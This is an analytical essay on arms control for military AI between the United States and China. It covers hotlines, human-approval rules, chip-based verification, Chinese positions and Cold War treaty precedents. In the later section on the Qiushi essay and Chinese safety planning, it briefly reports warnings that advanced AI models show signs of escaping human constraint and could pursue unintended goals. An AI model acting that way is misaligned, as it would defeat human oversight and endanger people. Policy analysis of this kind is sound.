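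Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small killer drones could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI, because outsiders can see a drone's size more easily than its software. But armies would have to give up many useful weapons. Daley considers a weaker bargain in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them. Both could keep developing AI, although Daley concedes that a leader expecting a lasting advantage would have no incentive to join.

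### What worked in past weapons bans

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times. They counted an agreement as a success only if states showed restraint in practice.

Military value has mattered most in whether states accept limits on a weapon, and they have mostly given up weapons they could do without. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but most countries have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to limit an AI capability that generals think will win wars.

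Simple bans also lasted better than rules with exceptions. In the early twentieth century, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and the restraint did not last. Drafting a rule around technical details is also dangerous. States had banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

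Several US-Soviet treaties worked for years despite their complicated rules. But they needed only two parties and limited what each side built or deployed in peacetime. A US-China agreement would also need only two parties, and a rule for avoiding accidents would be useful mainly before a war.

Scharre and Lamberth found that states did not always need formal inspections, but did need some way to see what the other side was doing. Whether an agreement was legally binding seemed to matter little, and the threat of retaliation mattered more. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, but its members have never used the "challenge inspections" they can demand of one another, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*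 (2025). The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and is notorious for violations.

Accidents can destroy restraint too. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. An autonomous weapon that acts in a way its operators didn't intend could have a similar effect, which is a good reason to have a way to explain mistakes quickly.

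These patterns come from few cases, and the explanations overlap. For example, states may find it easy to write a clear ban on a weapon because they do not want it much.

### A collision in the South China Sea

Stokes and Remler ask what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. The danger would be greater if one of the ships had a crew. Suppose an armed, uncrewed American patrol vessel loses its radio link in the South China Sea, turns across the path of a Chinese frigate and hits it, injuring several sailors. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether this was a malfunction or an attack, and a second American vessel is approaching.

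| Measure | What it would change | What it would reveal | How China could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | An American officer could explain the malfunction and promise to stop the second vessel | That the vessel failed, and roughly how | See whether the second vessel stops |
| Marking rule: autonomous vessels show a special light and radio signal | The captain would know in advance that nobody was aboard and could keep further away | Which vessels are autonomous and where they operate | Look and listen at sea |
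| Human-approval rule: a person must authorise every shot | The vessel could not fire on the frigate by itself after the collision | Very little, unless the United States had to prove compliance | No reliable way from outside |

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make an AI-driven military crisis less likely from measures that limit its consequences. A hotline mainly limits consequences. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines a similar malfunction in the same waters and proposes either a new hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and a separate military line since 2008. In 2020, the United States reportedly used the military line to reassure the Chinese military after American officials learned that it feared a surprise attack.

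Such channels work only if the other side answers, however, and Ruhl notes that Chinese officials ignored them during the 2023 spy balloon crisis. A claim of malfunction also may not be believed, since a country that rammed a frigate on purpose would make the same claim. The American officer's explanation would be more convincing if the second vessel stopped where the captain could see it.

Lamberth and Scharre propose something close to the marking rule, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous ships behave near other ships and perhaps for how they signal before using force. Each navy could write its own software, because the other would judge only what the ship did, but either could still change that behaviour with an update.

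A special light marking a vessel as uncrewed would carry some risk for its owner, because a hostile navy would know it could seize or ram the vessel without killing anyone. China took an American underwater drone near the Philippines in 2016, and the two governments settled the matter within days. But the light would not make an American vessel slower or less capable, so requiring one suits a country that wants to stay ahead.

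The human-approval rule would not have prevented the collision, because the error was in the vessel's steering. A rule that covered steering would require someone to supervise every manoeuvre, which would remove much of the reason for building an autonomous vessel. To prove that a person controlled the weapons, the United States might have to show China its software, message logs and radio links. Chinese engineers could use the same information to work out how to jam the links.

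### When human approval stops being cheap

Rules may change nothing if no one can check compliance. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. Governments that already intended to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons will comply with the 2024 pledge, but others can ignore it.

Stokes and his colleagues want Trump and Xi to have their officials work out how to implement and verify the pledge, but they do not say how verification would work. A more modest defence is that officials in each country could cite a public promise against colleagues who want to automate more of the launch process. It might help them do so, but there is no public evidence either way.

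Governments could also define human involvement so loosely that it means little. For example, a rule that required only human approval would have let one officer approve all of the roughly 1,000 AI-ranked targets from the first day of the Iran campaign. Even without sleeping, that officer would have had 86 seconds for each, too little for much thought. Ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each.

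A serious rule would have to say what the person must see, how long they have and whether they can realistically refuse. That would make it much more complicated than "no gas", and Scharre and Lamberth found that complicated rules on the use of weapons tend to fail in war.

The most serious difficulty is speed. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers its last kilometre in 25 seconds. A sailor could approve a shot at one or two such drones in that time, but probably not at fifty. If the enemy's defences fire without waiting for a person, the side that keeps the rule may lose its ship. Like the rule that told submarines to surface, this one would then do little harm in peacetime, but L could become very large once the fighting started.

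One reply is to exempt defensive fire and apply the rule to slower decisions, such as launching an attack. This would help, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as defence, and a commander who expects an attack may regard striking first as defensive. A better reply is that narrow agreements are mainly meant to prevent accidental war. A human-approval rule that stops one autonomous vessel from firing on a frigate in peacetime is useful even if both navies would abandon it on the first day of a war.

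### Checks built into chips

Some researchers hope better hardware could let countries prove they are complying while revealing little else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would monitor how the chip is used and produce statements that other countries could verify. For example, countries might prove that their drones require "a human in the loop in some sense".

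Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the two countries can't agree on one design, each could contribute its own processor, and the device would lock if the two produced different results. Daley adds that the monitored country should be able to check what information the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but they haven't shown that this works against a hostile state.

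Aarne and Petrie call the application to drones "quite speculative". Nobody knows how to translate an arms control promise into a rule that a chip can check. A country could also stop the verification at any moment, or replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war came. They think an agreement could still be stable if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. Responding in kind again depends on noticing in time that the other side has stopped.

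The technology for verifying treaties is also years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for verification were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own computations would take five and a half to eight years in total, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of them are in use.

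Some cruder checks already exist. Power meters and cloud providers' billing records can point to large AI projects, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested that software against deliberate evasion, and power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. These tools could help enforce a cap on training, but they could not show whether a person approved a strike.

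## China's view of limits from the weaker position

In nuclear talks, Americans often ask their Chinese counterparts why China won't accept the hotlines and launch notices that Washington and Moscow agreed on during the Cold War. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, answers in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) that the two superpowers were about equal and each feared a surprise attack by the other. China was much weaker and came to see arms control as something stronger countries imposed on it.

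### The test bans

China decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all tests except underground ones. All three had already tested many weapons above ground. China stayed out and exploded its first bomb the following year.

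Wu says that later American and Soviet proposals to limit testing reinforced a Chinese suspicion that the superpowers would test as much as they needed, then write a treaty to restrict everyone else. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. In Wu's view, the treaty preserved that gap and held back China's warhead designs and the reliability of its weapons.

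American critics of arms control object to an equal ceiling. Wu describes the opposite worry, that a freeze would stop the follower from catching up. Dodge counts the same treaty as a loss for the United States. Wu and Dodge could both be right about their own side's losses.

China now defends the nuclear test ban. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who runs the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the UN that nobody could challenge the consensus against testing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). This is some evidence that Beijing can accept a limit that leaves it at a disadvantage, since China, with 45 tests, would probably learn more from another test than the United States, with 1,050. The evidence is weaker if China has cheated, as Dodge suggests.

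Wu does not discuss AI, but the worry about a freeze applies easily to it. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, on why China did not sign the A Coruña document. Jin argues that the document had no way to offset the advantages of countries that moved early, and could entrench Western dominance. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. These are a journalist's explanations, not the government's, but they closely resemble the lesson Wu draws from the test bans.

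### Seatbelts for speeders

China is cool towards hotlines even though they do not freeze anybody's capabilities. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, report an expert view that Chinese leaders think crisis channels embolden the United States, much as a seatbelt might embolden a reckless driver. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. Rules that make close encounters safer also make it easier for American forces to stay, and agreeing to such rules may seem to accept their right to be there.

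Suppose American forces make 100 patrols a year near China, each patrol has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. The risk of fighting is then about 1% a year. A hotline that halves the chance of a collision turning into a fight would cut the risk to 0.5%. But if Washington feels safer and doubles its patrols, the risk returns to 1%, and China has twice as many patrols off its coast.

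If Washington adds only 50 patrols, the risk is 0.75%. An American official would call the hotline a success, but a Chinese official who minds the patrols more than the small risk of war might still prefer the old situation.

This helps explain why China has often been slow to take American calls in a crisis, or has not taken them at all. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the foreign ministry waited 12 hours to take the US ambassador's call. America's defence secretary and its top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

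But Freeman and McFarland offer several other explanations. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick call might waste that chance. Junior officials who talk to foreigners risk accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the top leaders to settle on a position, which can take days. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the gap in military power makes it harder for China to be as open as the United States.

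The evidence doesn't clearly favour the seatbelt argument over these other explanations. Freeman and McFarland do not show that American patrols increased after either hotline opened. China did welcome the American military's call in 2020, when it feared an attack. That fits the seatbelt argument, because the caller was promising restraint, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Chinese leaders answer calls when they think war may be close.

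China's official policy includes something close to the seatbelt argument. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the government opposes the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks, and wants to prevent crises in the first place.

Beijing used similar language in August 2026, after the United States and other countries complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice on advance notice. They apparently meant China's missile launch from a submarine in July. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused them of "hypocrisy and double standards" (CGTN's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms*, 2026). China does accept some advance notice. It has a notification agreement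 with Russia, and it warned some countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It seems to object mainly to a US-led group telling it when to give notice.

### Guardrails before or after good relations

Washington tends to want guardrails because relations are bad, while Beijing tends to want better relations first. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, traces part of the confusion to different meanings of "strategic stability". Western experts mean a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Chinese leaders instead mean a relationship in which the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system and respects its "core interests", which include Taiwan.

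The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit uses the same phrase for the relationship the two presidents plan to build. If Zhao is right, American readers should not assume the phrase refers to weapons.

Freeman and McFarland find that China often negotiates new channels after a crisis to repair relations, then leaves them unused in the next crisis. The presidential phone link of 1998 came out of talks that began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. If that pattern holds, the AI incident channel of September 2026 is a good sign for relations but weak evidence that anyone will answer it in a crisis.

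A channel with a narrower purpose might work better. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests using one only to find out whether an AI anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Each side would send a short standard report with the time, the sector affected, any signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem, leaving the question of blame for later. Freeman and McFarland like Ruhl's idea of a text channel on which an official could confirm receipt without replying. Both designs suit a system in which few people may speak for the government, though neither resolves the objection about speeding.

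### What China proposes

The foreign ministry's 2021 *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* of AI called on countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It did not ask them to stop seeking an ordinary advantage, and only a country that is already ahead can realistically hope for an absolute one.

In the same paper, the ministry said that weapons must remain under human control and that countries should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. It also called for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology, a demand that now applies most obviously to American chip controls.

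China became more specific in 2022, in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* for UN talks in Geneva. It suggested a treaty banning weapons that have all five of these traits:

1. They carry enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they start.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets.
5. They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

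China proposes to ban a kind of weapon that probably no general would want. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets would fall outside the ban if it had a working stop command or attacked only radar stations. China would regulate autonomous weapons outside the ban but let each country choose its own measures. It warned that general restrictions could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

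China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about civilian matters such as computing infrastructure, technical standards and help for developing countries. The government does not mention the plan in the military AI section of its arms control white paper, published four months later. There it repeats the call for human control and asks for a framework under the UN that includes all countries. It also says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but will keep bringing AI into its forces as its security requires.

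Elsewhere in the white paper, China's government rejects rules written by "certain country blocs" as a substitute for universal ones, which may help explain its reluctance to sign REAIM documents. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) notes that the white paper is the first on the subject since 2005 and may disappoint readers hoping for more detail about China's arsenal and strategic thinking.

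The table gives a rough judgement of what the two countries would give up under each main request. It includes China's long-standing proposal that nuclear powers promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first, because the proposal follows the same pattern.

| China's request | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual promise of no first use (draft treaty, 1994; repeated in 2024) | Loses an option it keeps partly to protect allies | Almost none, since China already makes this promise |
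| No pursuit of "absolute" military advantage (2021) | Large, if Washington took it seriously | Small while China is behind |
| Ban on weapons with all five traits (2022) | Almost none | Almost none |
| Human control and the ability to suspend weapons (2021, 2025) | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| Removal of technology barriers (2021, 2025) | Loses its chip controls | None; China would gain |

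American supporters of narrow agreements want China to adopt practices that American forces already follow. China does much the same in reverse.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more alarming text, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that armies are fielding autonomous platforms faster and that AI command systems are shortening the time for decisions, so a mistake by an algorithm could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also writes that the most advanced models show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

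Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also cautions that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view.

In the more familiar second part of the essay, Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for rounds of unilateral export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN. Qing Yuan argues that the resulting distrust makes it hard for the major powers to cooperate on military AI. A shorter version, published on the journal's website on 27 November under a different title, keeps the warning about human survival but leaves out the complaint about export controls, so reading it alone gives a misleading idea of the argument.

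Qing Yuan proposes building trust through "low-sensitivity" subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. Stokes and Remler favor nearly the opposite order because they think military AI is the easiest AI topic for the two countries. An American delegation that opens with military AI may therefore find that its Chinese counterparts regard it as one of the last things to settle.

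### The army's own plans

China is still trying to build a military that relies on AI. Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly pressed for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into weapons, command and support. This is an important part of the plan to largely modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by 2035 and make it "world-class" by the middle of the century. According to Yuan (2026), Chinese interest in military AI extends to nuclear command and control and to autonomous nuclear weapons systems, although the PLA has had difficulty adopting the technology.

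At A Coruña, Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang urged countries to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and said in the same statement that China would advance military intelligentization. These positions are consistent if China objects only to dominance by one country, but they are harder to reconcile with a strong fear of the technology itself. Qi writes that neither country wants to look weak in military AI and that both hope to use it to change the balance in their own favour.

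### Slowing the leader or fearing the technology

Some Americans, including Dodge and Hochberg, see China's proposals as a way to hold the United States back. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) call China's diplomacy on AI rules an "offensive". China's demand that nobody seek absolute advantage fits this reading well.

But none of these Chinese texts proposes a capability cap, which a government that mainly wanted to slow the leader would probably ask for. Their requests about technology barriers would do more to speed China up than to slow the leader. On 4 December 2026, after the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology for the fourth time, Guo Jiakun attacked the abuse of export controls and a "technological iron curtain" (Xinhua). Removing those controls may matter more to Beijing than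 restricting American weapons.

The case that China really fears AI's dangers rests partly on what it does outside military diplomacy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic researchers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a government safety framework that warns of AI development accelerating itself. Officials have little reason to put such warnings in domestic guidance just to influence Washington.

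The Party also has a political motive for keeping machines under control. Its leaders do not let junior officers answer foreign phone calls, so they are unlikely to be comfortable with weapons that make their own decisions, although they might trust software more than they trust some officers.

Fear can also lead a country away from a joint limit. Qi worries that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which would tempt the weaker side to use them before losing them. Because this is a fear of American AI working perfectly, China might ease it with more missiles, better hiding places or better AI of its own, none of which requires an agreement.

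Both motives are probably present. The fear of losing control looks real, at least for the most advanced civilian models, but China has drafted its military proposals so that they require it to give up very little. It is hard to tell how much Xi shares the views in these texts. Zhao says that Xi has sidelined many traditional nuclear experts, so scholars such as Wu may be better guides to China's past thinking than to its next decision.

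### What would separate the two readings

The clearest test of China's motives for supporting limits would be a rule that restricts it in an area where it is ahead. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could probably build armed ones in greater numbers than the United States. Washington could propose a limit on the size of autonomous swarms, or a rule that every swarm must return to base when it loses contact with its operators. China would probably at least be interested if it fears losing control of AI weapons, but would probably refuse if it wants only to slow the United States.

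A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because Chinese generals might dislike the inspections more than the limit, or might want the swarms for a war over Taiwan. A rule on what drones do when they lose contact would be a fairer test than a limit on numbers, because China would give up fewer weapons and other navies could sometimes watch how the drones behave.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the treaty, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and the Chinese government says no other member has received more. China also has the most declared industrial facilities, so it accepted inspections that fall most heavily on its own industry. But the treaty bans chemical weapons for every member, so it does not preserve anyone's lead, and the major powers did not think they needed these weapons very much.

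China could also show real concern without a treaty. It could narrow its list of five traits, for instance by agreeing to ban any weapon that nobody can stop. It could also publish rules that make PLA units test AI systems and keep a person in charge, whatever the United States does. In the white paper the government mentions quality control and training in military ethics, but gives no standards that an outsider could check. And if a Chinese military AI system fails near American forces, a quick message from Beijing admitting the fault would be strong evidence of concern, because China would give up some secrecy and pride by sending it.

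## The case that a rival's growing strength brings both sides to the table

If China distrusts limits partly because it is behind, it may become easier to negotiate with as it catches up. The United States may also become more willing to negotiate, since a country that expects to lose its lead has less reason to protect it. Supporters of this view can point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

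There are three versions of the argument, and they give Washington quite different advice.

### Who has to change their mind

In one version of this argument, the leader negotiates once it no longer expects to stay ahead, because by accepting a limit it gives up nothing it could have kept. Fujimoto and Benz argue something close to this about AI. In their history of nuclear policy, the United States first tried to lock in its lead over the Soviet Union, but much of that lead had gone by the early 1960s. Both sides kept looking for new advantages until the balance became dangerous, and arms control followed. They write that one could replace nuclear weapons with AI in this story and see a similar history unfolding. In their account, though, danger contributes as much as equality to starting the talks.

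In another version, the follower negotiates once it can do so as an equal. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, cautiously applies this argument to China's nuclear forces. Drawing on Wu Riqiang's work, Rust suggests that once China is confident its weapons would survive an attack, it may rely less on secrecy and become more interested in reassuring other countries. Rust expects this to help with steps to reduce nuclear risks, but sees little sense in asking China to join a three-way treaty on weapon numbers.

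In the last version, the leader builds so much that the follower becomes alarmed and asks for talks. Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, made this argument in 2020 while trying to bring China into nuclear negotiations. He said the United States knew how to win arms races and could spend an adversary "into oblivion" if it had to.

Rust and Billingslea were discussing nuclear weapons, so applying their arguments to AI takes some care. If Billingslea's argument holds for AI, Washington should speed up development, but if Rust's does, speeding up would delay an agreement by keeping China in the weaker position that makes it suspicious. If the leading country will negotiate only when it faces the prospect of losing, the United States will start negotiating at about the time it has least to bargain with.

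### Battleships, 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them half built, if Britain and Japan scrapped 36 between them. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, and Japan 315,000.

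Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century, but it accepted equality with the United States once it stopped expecting to stay ahead. In 1916 Congress had approved a building programme that would have given the United States a fleet at least as good as Britain's by the mid-1920s. Britain owed the Americans more than $4 billion from the war and could not afford to race them.

But the American threat was weaker than it looked. Many members of Congress no longer wanted to pay for the ships, so Hughes was partly trading away a fleet that the country might never have finished.

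Japan fits this argument less well. It wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, so it signed as an inferior. Its navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget, and American codebreakers reading its delegation's cables knew it would accept the lower figure. Fear of American shipyards probably mattered, but Japan also won a concession. The historian John Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home.

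In the naval race before the First World War, Germany's growing fleet brought Britain to the table, but when the talks failed, Britain still had the money to outbuild Germany and did so. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, had gone to Berlin in February 1912 to look for a deal. Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a war on the continent, and Britain refused. The German demand resembles China's preference for settling the political relationship before discussing weapons.

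### Missiles, 1969 to 1972

When President Lyndon Johnson proposed limiting missile defences in the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles and at first rebuffed the idea. The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had roughly as many by late 1969. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November.

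The timing of the US-Soviet talks fits the view that leaders negotiate when they are losing their lead, and equally the view that followers negotiate when they have nearly caught up. There is also some support for the view that frightening the follower works, since the US Senate voted to fund a missile defence system in June 1968 and the Soviet foreign minister said within days that Moscow was ready to talk. The dates are too close together to show which of these factors mattered most.

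The two sides were equal only in what they were counting. In 1969 the United States still had more than twice as many nuclear warheads in total as the Soviet Union.

Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* (2024) takes a more pessimistic view of SALT, arguing that neither government had stopped wanting to be ahead. The Americans needed the money for Vietnam, the Soviet economy was under strain, and both accepted limits because neither could get an advantage at a price it was willing to pay. That is plausible, and it does not really contradict the optimists, who need only a reason for the two sides to sign. But it means that either side could be expected to start racing again when it saw a chance to get ahead. The Heritage account also describes SALT as a cap on warheads, but the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers, a difference that turned out to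 be very important.

### Negotiating to keep an edge

Maurer found that American leaders privately judged arms proposals by how much relative advantage they would give the United States or the Soviet Union. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Maurer's main example is the missile defence half of SALT, which became the ABM Treaty. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted 12 missile defence sites and believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 on funding the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the rest soon, and began to favour a strict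 limit that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever the Senate would allow the United States.

In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two missile-defense sites each, and the Soviet side accepted the principle at once. Then the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard changed their minds. By 1971 the United States wanted four sites for every Soviet one, which it later reduced to two for one. Nixon and Kissinger finally decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed two sites each.

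So the United States accepted an equal limit in an area where its defence officials thought it was ahead. Soviet strength was only part of the reason. The Senate had made Laird and Packard doubt that they could use the lead, much as Congress had weakened the case for finishing the battleships in 1921. An American president might similarly limit some military AI system because Congress will not pay for it, whatever China does.

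The officials who cared most about advantage also made sure the treaty would let them return to competing in missile defence. It permitted research on new kinds of missile defence and some testing, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of a stable balance saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard saw it as a pause during which American technology could improve. Maurer thinks the treaty succeeded partly because the two groups had different time horizons, and each could believe it had won.

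Maurer's history suggests caution in interpreting the opening of talks, because a government may negotiate either because it has given up on winning or because it has found a way to win with less effort.

### The warheads left out

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Some American officials and senators wanted a ban before either side deployed them, and the SALT arms talks were the obvious place to negotiate one.

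Both governments made offers that they could expect the other to refuse. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), enforced by on-site inspections. This would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test, after the Americans had completed many of theirs. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither side tried very hard to reach a compromise. The first American MIRVs entered service in June 1970, and the 1972 agreement did not restrict them because it limited launchers rather than warheads.

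The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and was deploying it by the middle of the decade. Its missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the largest, compared with three on the main American missile.

Putting several warheads on each missile made the balance much less safe for both sides. Suppose that each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and that it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys only 500 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep the other 800. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

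By the late 1970s American officials worried about this danger to their own silos. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world full of such missiles would be like.

This case is evidence against waiting for a rival to grow stronger. The best time to ban these missiles was while only one country had them. Soviet progress made a ban more difficult because each side would then have had to dismantle weapons it was relying on. The case is also evidence against the argument that a leader should always refuse limits. The United States kept its lead for about five years and then faced a Soviet force that made better use of the same idea. It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a fair ban in 1970, and Washington did not find out.

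### Missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

The best evidence that a country can frighten a rival into talks is the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 and offered to negotiate in the meantime.

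The Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and came back in March 1985. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

The American deployment probably helped. Soviet leaders particularly feared the Pershing II, which they thought could strike their command posts within minutes, and the treaty eliminated it. But the talks collapsed before they succeeded, and they resumed as Gorbachev rose to power. Maurer notes that some observers attribute Gorbachev's concessions to his weak political position and his desire for the domestic benefits of an agreement. The United States was also behind in this class of missile, so the case does not show a country extending its lead until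 its rival gave in.

The American missiles were also useful for bargaining because the United States could take them away, and Soviet inspectors watched it destroy them. The Pentagon could similarly offer to withdraw a squadron of autonomous aircraft from Japan, but it could not convincingly offer to un-train the model that flies them.

### China has more warheads and still declines to talk

If growing strength makes a trailing rival more willing to accept limits, China's nuclear policy should show some sign of it by now. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 today. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at roughly 600, with more in production. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields.

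The latest official American estimate of China's nuclear stockpile is in the Pentagon's report of December 2025. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the report's finding that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" and complains that the Pentagon gave no figure for 2025. Production had slowed from the estimated 100 or so warheads a year that China had added since 2020, but the Pentagon still expects the stockpile to exceed 1,000 by 2030. For comparison, Breaking Defense (2025) cites estimates of about 3,700 American warheads and 4,300 Russian ones.

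Over the same years, Beijing has resisted nuclear arms control talks. The two governments last held them in November 2023, before China suspended them over Taiwan. When Trump called for talks on "denuclearization" in August 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join (The Hill, *China flips the script on nuclear arms control*, 2025). The Pentagon's report that December found "no appetite" in China for such discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

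Trump raised the subject again in October 2026. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones, and that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题* (2026)).

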